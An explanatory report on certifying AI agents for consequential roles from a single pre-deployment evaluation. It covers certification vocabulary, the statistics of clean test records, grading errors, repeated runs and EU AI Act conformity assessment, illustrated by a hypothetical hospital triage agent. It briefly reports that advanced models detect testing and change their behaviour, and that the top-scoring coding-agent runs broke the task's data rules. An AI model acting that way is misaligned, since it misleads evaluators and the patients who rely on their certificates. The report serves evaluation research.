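# Certifying AI agents for high-stakes use on the basis of a single pre-deployment evaluation

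## What it means to certify an AI agent for a consequential role

An assessor certifies an AI agent by checking it against stated criteria and, if it meets them, confirming this in writing. Regulators, companies and private assessors now have to decide whether to certify software that prescribes drugs, drives cars or acts for a business, and AI models that a developer wants to release to the public. They often base the decision on a single assessment done before use begins.

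Certification is older than AI, and aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices all rely on it. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the UK government unit CDEI reported from interviews across such fields that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature, after the standards and test methods it depends on. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual certification programme as one for mass-produced goods, in which an assessor examines the product and may check periodically that the factory still makes the same thing. An AI agent is harder to certify this way because parts of it can change overnight, and the buyer may not hear about it.

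### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, through software tools or in the physical world, with limited human direction at each step. For example, a program that reads a patient's record, decides how urgent the case is and moves the patient up the queue is an agent, while a chatbot that explains what a fever can mean is not. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish how much an agent is able to do, which depends on its tools, from how far its designers let it act without its user. The same agent could suggest a place in the queue, wait for a nurse to approve each move, or reorder the queue by itself while the nurse watches a log. An assessor who has tested only how well it suggests places knows little about how it would perform when reordering the queue by itself.

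A role is high-stakes, or consequential, when a mistake in it can do serious or irreversible harm to someone. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, classes a system by the harm it could do before counting safeguards. Under this method, a developer can't argue that the stakes are low because a nurse double-checks everything. This seems right, partly because the double-check also needs testing.

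A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests or reviews of an AI system before it is put to use. A certificate is an assessor's written statement that the system met stated criteria. An approval is a decision by an authority or company to allow the system's use in a given role. Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines the word as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. A certificate carries no such permission, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, adds that the assurance it gives is not by itself a legal guarantee. A hospital can approve an uncertified agent or reject a certified one.

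### The model and the system around it

In a hypothetical case, a software company develops a triage agent for hospital emergency departments. The agent reads the intake note and vital signs, asks the patient a few questions on a tablet, assigns an urgency level and places the patient in the queue. It runs on a language model that the company rents from a separate supplier. An evaluator tests the agent, finds that it meets the criteria and certifies it, and the hospital approves it for adult walk-in patients. A week later, the supplier updates the model. The hospital has not changed any settings, and the tablet looks the same as before.

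The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is the model together with its instructions, its tools and permissions, the data it reads, the safeguards around it and the place where it runs. Srivastava calls this the configured system and argues that a decision to deploy is always a decision about it. In the triage case, the model only produces text. Whether a bad output reaches a patient depends on whether the agent may write directly to the queue, whether a nurse has time to look, and whether a fixed rule sends everyone with chest pain to a doctor regardless of the model's output. A good model can be part of a dangerous system, so a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that the system is safe for patients.

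The supplier's update changes one component, which neither the hospital nor the software company controls. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, describes how a system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider quietly updated the model. A log of known changes would not fully solve the problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one agent in commercial use, found that performance also changed when the operator had recorded no release. The update may well have improved the triage agent, but the evaluator tested the previous version, and nobody at the hospital knows whether the new one is better.

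### Three questions inside one certificate

A certificate involves three questions: what the system did in the test, whether that is good enough for the role, and whether a hospital may use it. People read it as the answer to a single question.

Certifying an AI agent for a consequential role means asking how it performed on the evaluation, whether that performance shows it is fit for the role, and whether to permit its use. Only the first question has a purely factual answer. Answering the second requires choosing a standard and judging whether the evidence is relevant to this role and these patients. The third requires a person or body with the authority to give permission, who also weighs factors that no test covers. A hospital with no triage nurse at night might sensibly accept an agent that a well-staffed hospital should refuse, even if the test results were identical.

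Some designs merge the three on purpose. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "trust certification" in which the share of simulated tests that an agent passes determines a verdict, and the verdict controls the software that lets agents into live use. The software admits agents above an upper threshold and blocks those below a lower one. Between the two, a human with the right authority must sign off. This process is quick, treats every agent alike, and prevents a manager in a hurry from approving a failing agent. But an overall pass rate gives a failure on a heart attack the same weight as a failure on a sprained ankle. And above the upper threshold nobody asks the second or third question, because whoever picked the threshold answered them in advance, perhaps without having triage in mind.

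Srivastava's method puts everything into one record but treats the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision as separate steps. A named authority makes the decision, which has conditions and applies for a limited period. He says nobody has yet shown that this leads to better decisions.

The model update shows why it matters to separate the three questions. The answer to the first still holds, because the update doesn't change what the old version did. The second question is open again. The permission, which answers the third, stays in force until someone with authority acts, so the agent keeps sorting patients under an approval based on evidence about a different system.

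### From criteria to withdrawal

A certification starts with criteria. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot support confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Criteria for the triage agent could fail in the same way if they covered the urgency levels but not what happens when a patient stops answering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the criteria for release to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the range of things it can do. Some of the choices are not technical, such as how many urgent patients the agent may rank too low in return for a shorter queue. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, argues that governments, rather than standards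 bodies, should set such aims.

The next element is the scope, which is the version, tools, users, tasks and setting that the approval covers. For the triage agent, that might be one model version, one hospital's record system, and adults who walk in while a nurse is on duty. A narrow scope stays close to the evidence but goes out of date quickly, and a broad one lasts longer by covering situations that nobody tested. A buyer should also check whether the certificate covers the product itself. The working group warns that people often think a product is certified when the certificate covers only the company's management system (its procedures for running its work). The software company could have excellent procedures and still make a poor triage agent.

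Then the evaluator assesses. Agents make this harder than it is for a program that gives one answer, because, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, an agent produces a whole sequence of decisions, tool calls and changes to its surroundings. Suppose the triage agent opens the wrong patient's record and arrives at the correct urgency level by luck. A score for final answers would count that as a success. (How many test cases an evaluator needs, and what error rate a clean result can rule out, is a statistical matter.)

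After the assessment, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the assessor reviews whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, then decides whether it shows that the system meets the requirements, and only then issues the statement. The hospital's approval is a separate decision made by different people.

The next step is monitoring. In a consumer goods scheme, an inspector may take products off the shelf and retest them. For the triage agent, the hospital could compare the urgency levels it assigned with what doctors later found, and the software company could watch for changes to the model version.

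The certificate may be renewed, suspended or withdrawn because its term ends or because of what the monitors find. NIST's glossary entry *Suspension* defines the term as a temporary restriction by the body that issued the statement, for all or part of its scope. NIST's *Withdrawal* defines the stronger measure as revocation or cancellation. So the evaluator could suspend the certificate for patients with chest pain and leave the rest in place. The suspension affects the queue only if the hospital hears of it and changes its own approval.

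Researchers disagree about how much of the old evidence remains valid after the model update. Feng and colleagues, who propose certificates for an agent's level of autonomy, hold that any change to the model, the tools or the setting can invalidate the certificate. The developer would then repeat the whole procedure, with a faster review if the change is minor. Srivastava would discard only the evidence that the change affects. A test showing that the fixed rule for chest pain works whatever the model produces would still count after the update, but tests of the model's own judgement of urgency would not. His approach requires less retesting, but somebody must have recorded beforehand which evidence depends on which component. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want each certificate to list the conditions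 it depends on and to lapse or drop in status when they no longer hold. They concede that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification.

### Who evaluates, and who pays

A developer can evaluate its own agent. It knows the system better than anyone, it funds the work itself, and nobody has to select an evaluator, but it also wants to sell the agent. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a launch date. ISO/IEC call a developer's own statement a declaration and reserve "certification" for statements by independent third parties. Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. Triage does not meet the first condition, because a faulty agent could do serious harm.

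The developer can also hire an outside evaluator, who brings a fresh perspective and has a reputation to protect. The developer usually picks the firm and negotiates the contract. Whether the evaluation is independent depends on who controls the evaluator. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is still doing a first-party assessment, the same category as the developer's own. Brundage and colleagues add that a fee that does not depend on the result is necessary but not sufficient, because the evaluator may want next year's contract or continued access to the model. They would like payment models that remove the direct financial tie.

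In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require more than freedom of judgement. They say evaluators also need the means to run and repeat the tests, and institutions stable enough to keep going. If the triage agent's evaluator lost access to the system on the day it issued the certificate, it cannot rerun any tests after the update, however honest it is.

The remaining kind of certifier is a public authority. Legislation gives it the task, and taxpayers or applicants' fees pay for it, so the developer cannot choose a more lenient one. It can also forbid use, which a private firm cannot. Its weak points are expertise, staff and speed, and being public does not guarantee that it controls the testing. Adan and colleagues examined joint tests by government AI safety institutes from several countries. They found that Kenya's institute had written tasks and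 translated test data for an exercise on AI agents, but found no record that it ran any of the models.

Many schemes mix these arrangements. Carnahan and Phelps describe US regulators that write the rules and recognise private laboratories to apply them. EU member states designate private "notified bodies" for similar work. The developer may still choose its assessor in these schemes, but only from a list that the authority controls.

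### Why one evaluation appeals, and why people object

A certificate appeals to the hospital, which has no AI specialists and needs an answer this quarter, because it gives the board a yes or no signed by someone else. The developer pays only once. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that when buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones who use the same marketing language, they discount everyone's claims, and sellers lose the financial incentive to be careful. An independent certificate lets careful sellers prove that they are careful. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit can also help a buyer show later that it took reasonable care.

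Papakonstantinou and colleagues advocate certification but criticise current testing on three grounds. Evaluators mostly test models rather than the systems in use. Advanced models increasingly detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour (evaluation awareness). Even a flawless evaluation before release shows only how a system behaves at one point in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reaches the same view about machines such as robots and cars, and proposes a safety argument that operators keep revising with evidence from use.

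The timing problem is older in computer security. *SoK* (2026), a study of Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, describes evaluations that take months while the vendor ships new versions weekly or daily, so the certificate covers a version customers no longer use. Certifiers could instead certify the vendor's process for producing versions, or a small stable core of the product, but the study finds that either option gives up part of what a certificate now means, and that no scheme yet has a workable form of either.

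Mandatory certification also faces an objection from the opposite direction. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, treats certification before release as a form of licensing and records the worry that it would protect large incumbents from new competitors. One commenter warned that licensing could delay the correction of errors in products already in use. This is a serious concern for triage, because if every update needed a full re-evaluation, the hospital might run a version with a known fault for months while the repaired one waited to be evaluated.

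None of these critics argues against testing an agent before use. The quarrel is over how much the first test should settle, and for a real system that depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who assessed the system? For the triage agent, this includes who chose the evaluator and who paid.
2. On what evidence? The evaluator may have tested the model alone or the whole agent, on old records or with a nurse and real patients.
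3. How long does the approval last? It may end on a fixed date, or run until somebody objects.
4. What change reopens it? The supplier's update is the obvious candidate, but a new tool, a new group of patients or a serious mistake could do so too.
5. Who can contest or withdraw it? The software company will want a way to challenge a refusal, and a patient whom the agent ranked too low will want a way to challenge the approval.

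## How much one passed test proves

Suppose the triage agent correctly ranks all 100 patients in an evaluator's test. The software company will want to advertise it as "100% accurate", but the hospital wants to know how often it will get a patient wrong once it is running the queue. The test result proves less about that than most people expect.

### A clean record

Assume for now that the agent never changes and that each test patient is an independent draw from the patients it will meet in use. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a patient wrong. It gets one patient right with probability 1 − p, and n patients in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 10%, a run of 100 correct answers would be a freak event, at about 3 in 100,000. If p were 1%, the same run would happen 37% of the time, so nobody could treat 1% as refuted. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure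 rate that would produce a clean record only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The exact value of p is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the test results, and the approximation 3/n is called the "rule of three".

| Test cases, all passed | Shortcut (3/n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Possible failures per 100,000 uses |
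|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 2,951 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.19% | 1,191 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.60% | 597 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 30 |

The table includes a row for 250 because physicians in one Utah pilot review the first 250 prescriptions. The last column gives upper bounds, and the agent's true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that the method gives a bound below the true rate at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular agent is safe, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

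Short runs of good behaviour prove very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which works out when an agent can be allowed to act without sign-off, finds that after ten clean approvals an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Even an agent that fails on only 0.5% of its actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that it goes too far to conclude from such numbers that testing is close to worthless, and the arithmetic supports her. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, it would pass a 520-prompt test with no harmful answers only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the same test would come back clean 59.4% of the time. Reducing the chance of a clean result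 to below 5% would take 2,995 prompts at that rate, and nearly 300,000 at a rate of one in 100,000. Tests of ordinary size can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, even catastrophic ones.

The bound also covers only the full mix of cases. If 20 of the evaluator's 500 patients were having heart attacks and the agent ranked all 20 correctly, the bound for heart attacks is 14%, not 0.6%. A hospital that cares most about those patients should ask for the heart attack bound.

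When developers test before release whether a model could carry out a dangerous task, the reassuring result is that it never succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a result proves about an agent that can keep trying. Its example is a task with four milestones, where the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, these results rule out a greater than 1% chance of the agent finishing the task within 169 attempts in real use if every failure sends it back to the start, but only within 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the evaluator's prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

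### When some cases fail

Suppose the triage agent ranks 96 of 100 patients correctly. The standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well. The 95% interval runs from 90.1% to 98.9%. If the true rate were 90.1%, the agent would score 96 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98.9%, the agent would score 96 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A hospital that requires a true rate above 95% therefore cannot tell from this test whether the agent meets that requirement.

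To show with 95% confidence that an agent's true pass rate exceeds 95%, the evaluator needs 59 cases with no failures, 93 with one or 181 with four. On a 100-case test, only a score of 99 or 100 is enough. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the control programs of simulated robots, gives a figure of about 45 trials without failure for the same 5% limit at 90% confidence, and warns that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the limit. An agent that keeps passing 96% of its cases would need more than 1,300. *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. That saves money, but an evaluator who keeps adding cases until the score is high enough needs a stricter calculation, because each check of the score is another chance to pass by luck.

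Few approval rules allow for luck. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposed a "trust certification" in June 2026 that requires a 95% pass rate for approval and 80% for human review. It compares the raw pass rate with the threshold, with no adjustment for luck. On a 100-case test, an agent with a true rate of 93% would be approved 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would miss approval 21% of the time. The rule does stop bad agents, because one with a true rate of 85% would be approved on fewer than 2 tests in 1,000. The errors are confined to agents near the threshold, but developers will tune their agents until they are close to it.

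Smaller tests make this worse. The test suites in the proposal's own pilot had 30 scenarios each. An agent that passed 29 of 30 would score 96.7% and win approval, though its true rate could be as low as 83%. Even 30 out of 30 leaves a failure rate of 9.5% possible. (The pilot compared ways of writing scenarios and did not try out the thresholds.)

A simple fix is to compare the threshold with the lower end of the interval. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a business agent qualifies for deployment, does this on 375 held-out clinical cases. The agent handles the cases where its confidence score is high enough and passes the rest to people. The method computes a 95% lower bound for the cases the agent keeps, then combines it with an assumed success rate for the human reviewers, which it treats as exact. If the reviewers are tired or hurried and do worse than assumed, the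 combined figure will be too high, and the test would not reveal it.

### Certifying the most frequent answer

In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) proposes a method that needs much less human labour. The evaluator asks the agent the same question several times, typically ten, groups the answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by size. A person then checks the top-ranked answer on 50 to 100 randomly drawn questions. The certified "reliability level" is the number of correct top answers divided by one more than the number of questions checked. With 96 correct out of 100, that is 96/101, or 95.0%.

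The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs no access to the model's internals. The user picks a target, such as 90%, and the method returns the agent's most frequent answer, or its top two or three if one is not enough. For a new question from the same pool, the chance that this set contains an acceptable answer is at least the target. With n test questions, that chance exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), or about one percentage point for 100 questions. The guarantee holds even if the agent is biased, because a worse agent gets a larger set or a lower guaranteed level.

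The score of 96 out of 100 that did not settle the question earlier is enough for a 95% certificate here because the two calculations measure different things. Mouzouni's guarantee holds on average over all the sets of questions the evaluator might have drawn. Dividing by n + 1 keeps the certified level slightly below the true rate on average, but a single lucky draw can push it above the true rate, and a hospital has only one certificate. An agent whose top answer is right 93% of the time would get 95 or more out of 100 right in 29% of draws.

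Mouzouni says the guarantee breaks if somebody picks the test set by hand, if the agent is updated after the check, or if users choose hostile questions after seeing the test set. He tried the method only on single questions with single answers, not on an agent that talks to a patient and then edits a queue. The certificate also applies to the most frequent of ten answers, so it doesn't cover a hospital that runs the agent once per patient. With a 90% target, GPT-4.1's answer sets held an acceptable answer 95.6% of the time on school mathematics but only 70.7% on a programming test. Mouzouni's explanation is that a set of the agent's answers can't contain a solution the agent never produces. This is fair in theory, but somebody who relied on the 90% target would still feel misled.

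Agreement between runs can also be misleading on its own. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed failed tasks and compared three ways for an agent to recover: retrying, verifying the result so far, or handing over to another agent. For one model, separate runs agreed on the best option 85.4% of the time, but the chosen option worked only 1.4% of the time. The runs agreed because all three options failed and so tied at zero.

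The September paper also measured how many runs it takes to certify that one option is the best. When the best option succeeded 40 percentage points more often than its rival, 128 runs per option were enough in 97.9% of trials. When the gap was 6 points, 512 runs per option were enough in fewer than 0.1%. Real gaps between recovery options are typically 5 to 10 points, so Xu and colleagues estimate that a certificate would need hundreds or thousands of runs per option. No number of runs can certify an exact tie, because a difference too small to detect would make the certificate false. Almost nobody therefore has the budget to show that the triage agent always picks the best way to recover from a crashed record system.

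### What these figures assume

All of this arithmetic rests on five assumptions:

- The test cases are independent of each other.
- They resemble the cases met in use.
- The version stays the same.
- The grading is correct.
- Nobody has picked the best of several attempts.

Agents put every one of them under strain.

If an evaluator writes 20 patient stories and makes 25 variants of each, the 500 cases are not independent, because an agent that fails one variant will probably fail others of the same story. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per story and ρ is the correlation among them. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 500 cases carry about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur, who applies this correction to AI safety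 tests, calls it a first approximation. She also warns that a long adversarial session in which an expert sends a hundred messages is one trial, not a hundred, because each message depends on the previous reply.

The second assumption, that the test resembles real use, is harder to check. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs a wider uncertainty interval, and two models that differ clearly on the test questions may not differ clearly on that population. Even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as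 closely as they resembled the queries. She notes that the queries were ordinary, and that a test of deliberate attacks may be closer to real attacks than to ordinary queries.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, but the improved programs kept only a third of their gain on flights from the following year. Tests can also miss much of what they should cover. Under the June proposal, tests should cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, but in its pilot the best way of generating scenarios covered 48.3%. The gap between test and use can widen further if an agent recognizes that it is being tested.

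Human review during a trial changes what the trial measures. If a nurse corrects the agent's bad rankings before they reach the queue, a month without failures is partly due to the nurse's corrections. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that the evaluator has bounded the failure rate with review, but the operator needs the rate without it.

Evaluators may be unable to confirm that an agent stays unchanged even during the test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of the models, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to serve and could change it at any time. The measured variation therefore includes the effects of any changes made during the runs.

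Grading errors are common, and they look like ordinary scores. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed results from the raw records of two public leaderboards. On one, a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the test by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent often finished without triggering that ending. The grader had graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and the system had stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations, the overall gap disappeared. On the other leaderboard, a newer version of the grader misread four saved files, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without any error message.

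The tests themselves can be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. An earlier OpenAI audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 cases from three sets of physics questions and blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148.

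Most of these errors made the system look worse than it was, and a regulator might accept a test that is too strict. Errors that make a system look better are more dangerous. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests, for example, check so little that an incomplete fix passes. If a triage grader catches only 80% of the agent's mistakes, a clean result on 500 patients puts the upper bound on the agent's error rate at 0.75% instead of 0.6%. If the grader misses every mistake of a certain kind, the result gives no bound for that kind.

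The last assumption concerns repeated attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on 500 coding tasks, with and without a setting that is supposed to remove randomness, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The same configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and the setting did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. A developer can truthfully report any of these three figures, even if the agent will get only one try with a patient.

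An agent's result can change when the same test is repeated. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 test points passed in some of five identical runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. Because results vary, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs every task five times and estimates the chance of passing several runs in a row. An agent that passes a task 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing it five times in a row.

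The evidence is mixed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each, averaged 90.82%, and got the same score every time on 48 of them. Strong models may be more consistent on tasks like these. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a grader that checks only the end state can give the same score to runs that went quite differently. And if an agent does the same thing every time, running 50 tasks five times still provides about 50 independent cases, not 250.

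When results vary between runs, a developer can improve an agent's chance of passing by submitting only the best one. An agent with a true success rate of 93% has a 29% chance of passing a 100-case test with a threshold of 95. If the developer can run five fresh tests and submit the best result, the chance rises to 82%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against picking a run after seeing the results. The best run may also have scored highest because it broke the rules. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiments, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, and those 10 included the seven highest scores.

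### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose the triage agent has a serious fault, such as mishandling patients who stop answering halfway through, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If two evaluators work independently, there is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both miss it.

Multiplying the two miss rates is right only if the second evaluator's chance of missing the fault is still 20% after the first has missed it. If both use the same test set, and nobody in it stops answering, the second is certain to miss the fault too. The hospital then pays for two evaluations and still has a 20% chance of missing the fault. Most real pairs would fall between these two cases. If there is a 15% chance that the shared test set cannot reveal the fault, and the rest of each evaluator's 20% miss rate comes from independent mistakes, both miss the fault about 15% of the time.

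Twenty per cent may be generous. In the June proposal's pilot, the researchers planted 25 faults in agents and ran the generated test suites against them. The suites caught between 40% and 57% of the faults on average, depending on how the researchers had written the scenarios. Two independent evaluators who each miss half of all faults would together miss a quarter.

Using different test sets does not guarantee independence. Kaur found that the two safety tests she compared with real queries draw on a narrow and partly redundant range of prompts, so two evaluators who each use a different one could share a blind spot. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro has a related weakness. It reviewed tasks by two routes. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and five software engineers per task found 249. The engineers marked 9.4% of the whole benchmark as having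 tests that check too little, which lets bad work pass, against 4.1% for the agents. But both routes examined only the 286 tasks, out of 731, that a single automated filter had flagged, so neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed.

A second evaluator adds a fee and also makes it more likely that a good agent is rejected. If each evaluator independently fails a good agent 10% of the time, and the hospital requires both to pass it, a good agent fails 19% of the time. That is acceptable for some roles. For others, the money might be better spent on more cases from the first evaluator, since 1,000 cases without a failure give half the upper bound on the failure rate that 500 do. More cases from the same evaluator will not expose a broken grader, though.

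Liu's findings are a good example of what a second evaluator can catch. He found the errors by recomputing the results from the leaderboards' published records, without running any agents. None of the errors was visible in the scores. The maintainers of the first leaderboard confirmed its three errors within five weeks. A hospital that pays for a second evaluation should ask for new test patients and for access to the first evaluator's raw records.

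## European Union: certificates under the AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, determines whether a "high-risk" system needs an outside evaluator, so the hospital would not have to decide this alone for the triage agent. A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Someone must check the system against these requirements before it goes on sale or into use, a step legally known as a conformity assessment. The provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name (here, the software company), and the deployer is the organisation that uses it (the hospital).

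The provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark, and may then sell it in every member state without final approval from a public authority. Where the law requires an outside assessor, the provider must first obtain the assessor's certificate.

### Who has to call in an outsider

The outside assessor is a notified body, usually a private testing or certification company that a member state has designated for the work. Notified bodies do not assess most kinds of high-risk system.

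The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, if that law requires a third-party check. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, hiring and policing. The table below combines *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, with the changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

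| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where those standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring and education | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
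| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and (since 2026) machinery | Nobody under the AI Act; the product laws will take in similar requirements | Depends on the product law |

The AI Act's biometric category covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions, but not using a face to unlock a phone.

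Under the provider-only procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) complies with the Act. It also compares the technical documentation with the high-risk requirements and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system in use match the documentation. So a company that sells an agent for rejecting job applicants declares for itself that the agent conforms. The Act relies on penalties, one of the conditions that Carnahan and Phelps set for such declarations, and its fines are large. The Commission can later move any of these uses to the notified-body procedure, after weighing how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

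The triage agent falls into two rows of the table. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, and if only that listing applied, the software company could assess its own agent. But the agent is almost certainly a medical device too. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, note that software guiding diagnosis or treatment is in the highest device class if a wrong decision could kill. Since the 2026 amendment, a system covered by both Annex III and a listed product law follows the product law's procedure, so the software company needs a notified body. This requirement comes from medical device law, so it doesn't apply to a hiring agent, even though such an agent can do comparable damage to somebody's life.

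Jacobs and colleagues think this dependence on older product laws is a mistake. Those laws rank products by physical hazards and mostly predate AI, so they don't account for the danger an AI component adds. If the product law requires no third-party check, the AI component is not high-risk under Annex I, and the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy don't apply either. Their example is custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside assessment even when they are in a high-risk class.

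### The procedure in Annex VII

To start the full notified-body procedure in Annex VII, the provider picks a notified body and sends it an application with the technical documentation, a description of the provider's quality management system and a written declaration that it has not filed the same application with another body. The declaration stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the best result. Article 45, as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, also requires notified bodies to tell each other about negative results.

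The provider pays for the conformity assessment. BSI, the British standards body, wants to become a notified body, and its price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), includes an application fee that BSI keeps even if the application fails. Brundage and colleagues called this kind of fee necessary but not sufficient.

Two groups of providers cannot freely choose their assessor. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the notified body is replaced by a market surveillance authority, the public authority that oversees products already on sale in each country. When one company has built both a general-purpose AI model and a system on top of it, the 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. This rule exempts Annex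 I products, and most other uses need no third-party assessment, so it mainly affects biometric systems from the large AI developers.

After receiving the application, the notified body examines the quality management system, including the provider's plan for monitoring the system once customers use it. Jacobs and colleagues consider this half of the assessment essential because a one-time inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can predict. The assessor therefore needs to know how the provider reacts when the system's behaviour changes.

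The notified body then assesses the system itself, using the technical documentation. Where it needs to, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may ask for the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable means of checking has failed and it can give reasons for the request.

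Most of the evidence for a certificate may come from the provider's own tests. The Act does not specify a number of test cases or a maximum failure rate. Until technical standards set these figures, one notified body could accept 100 cases without a failure for a triage agent and another could require 3,000.

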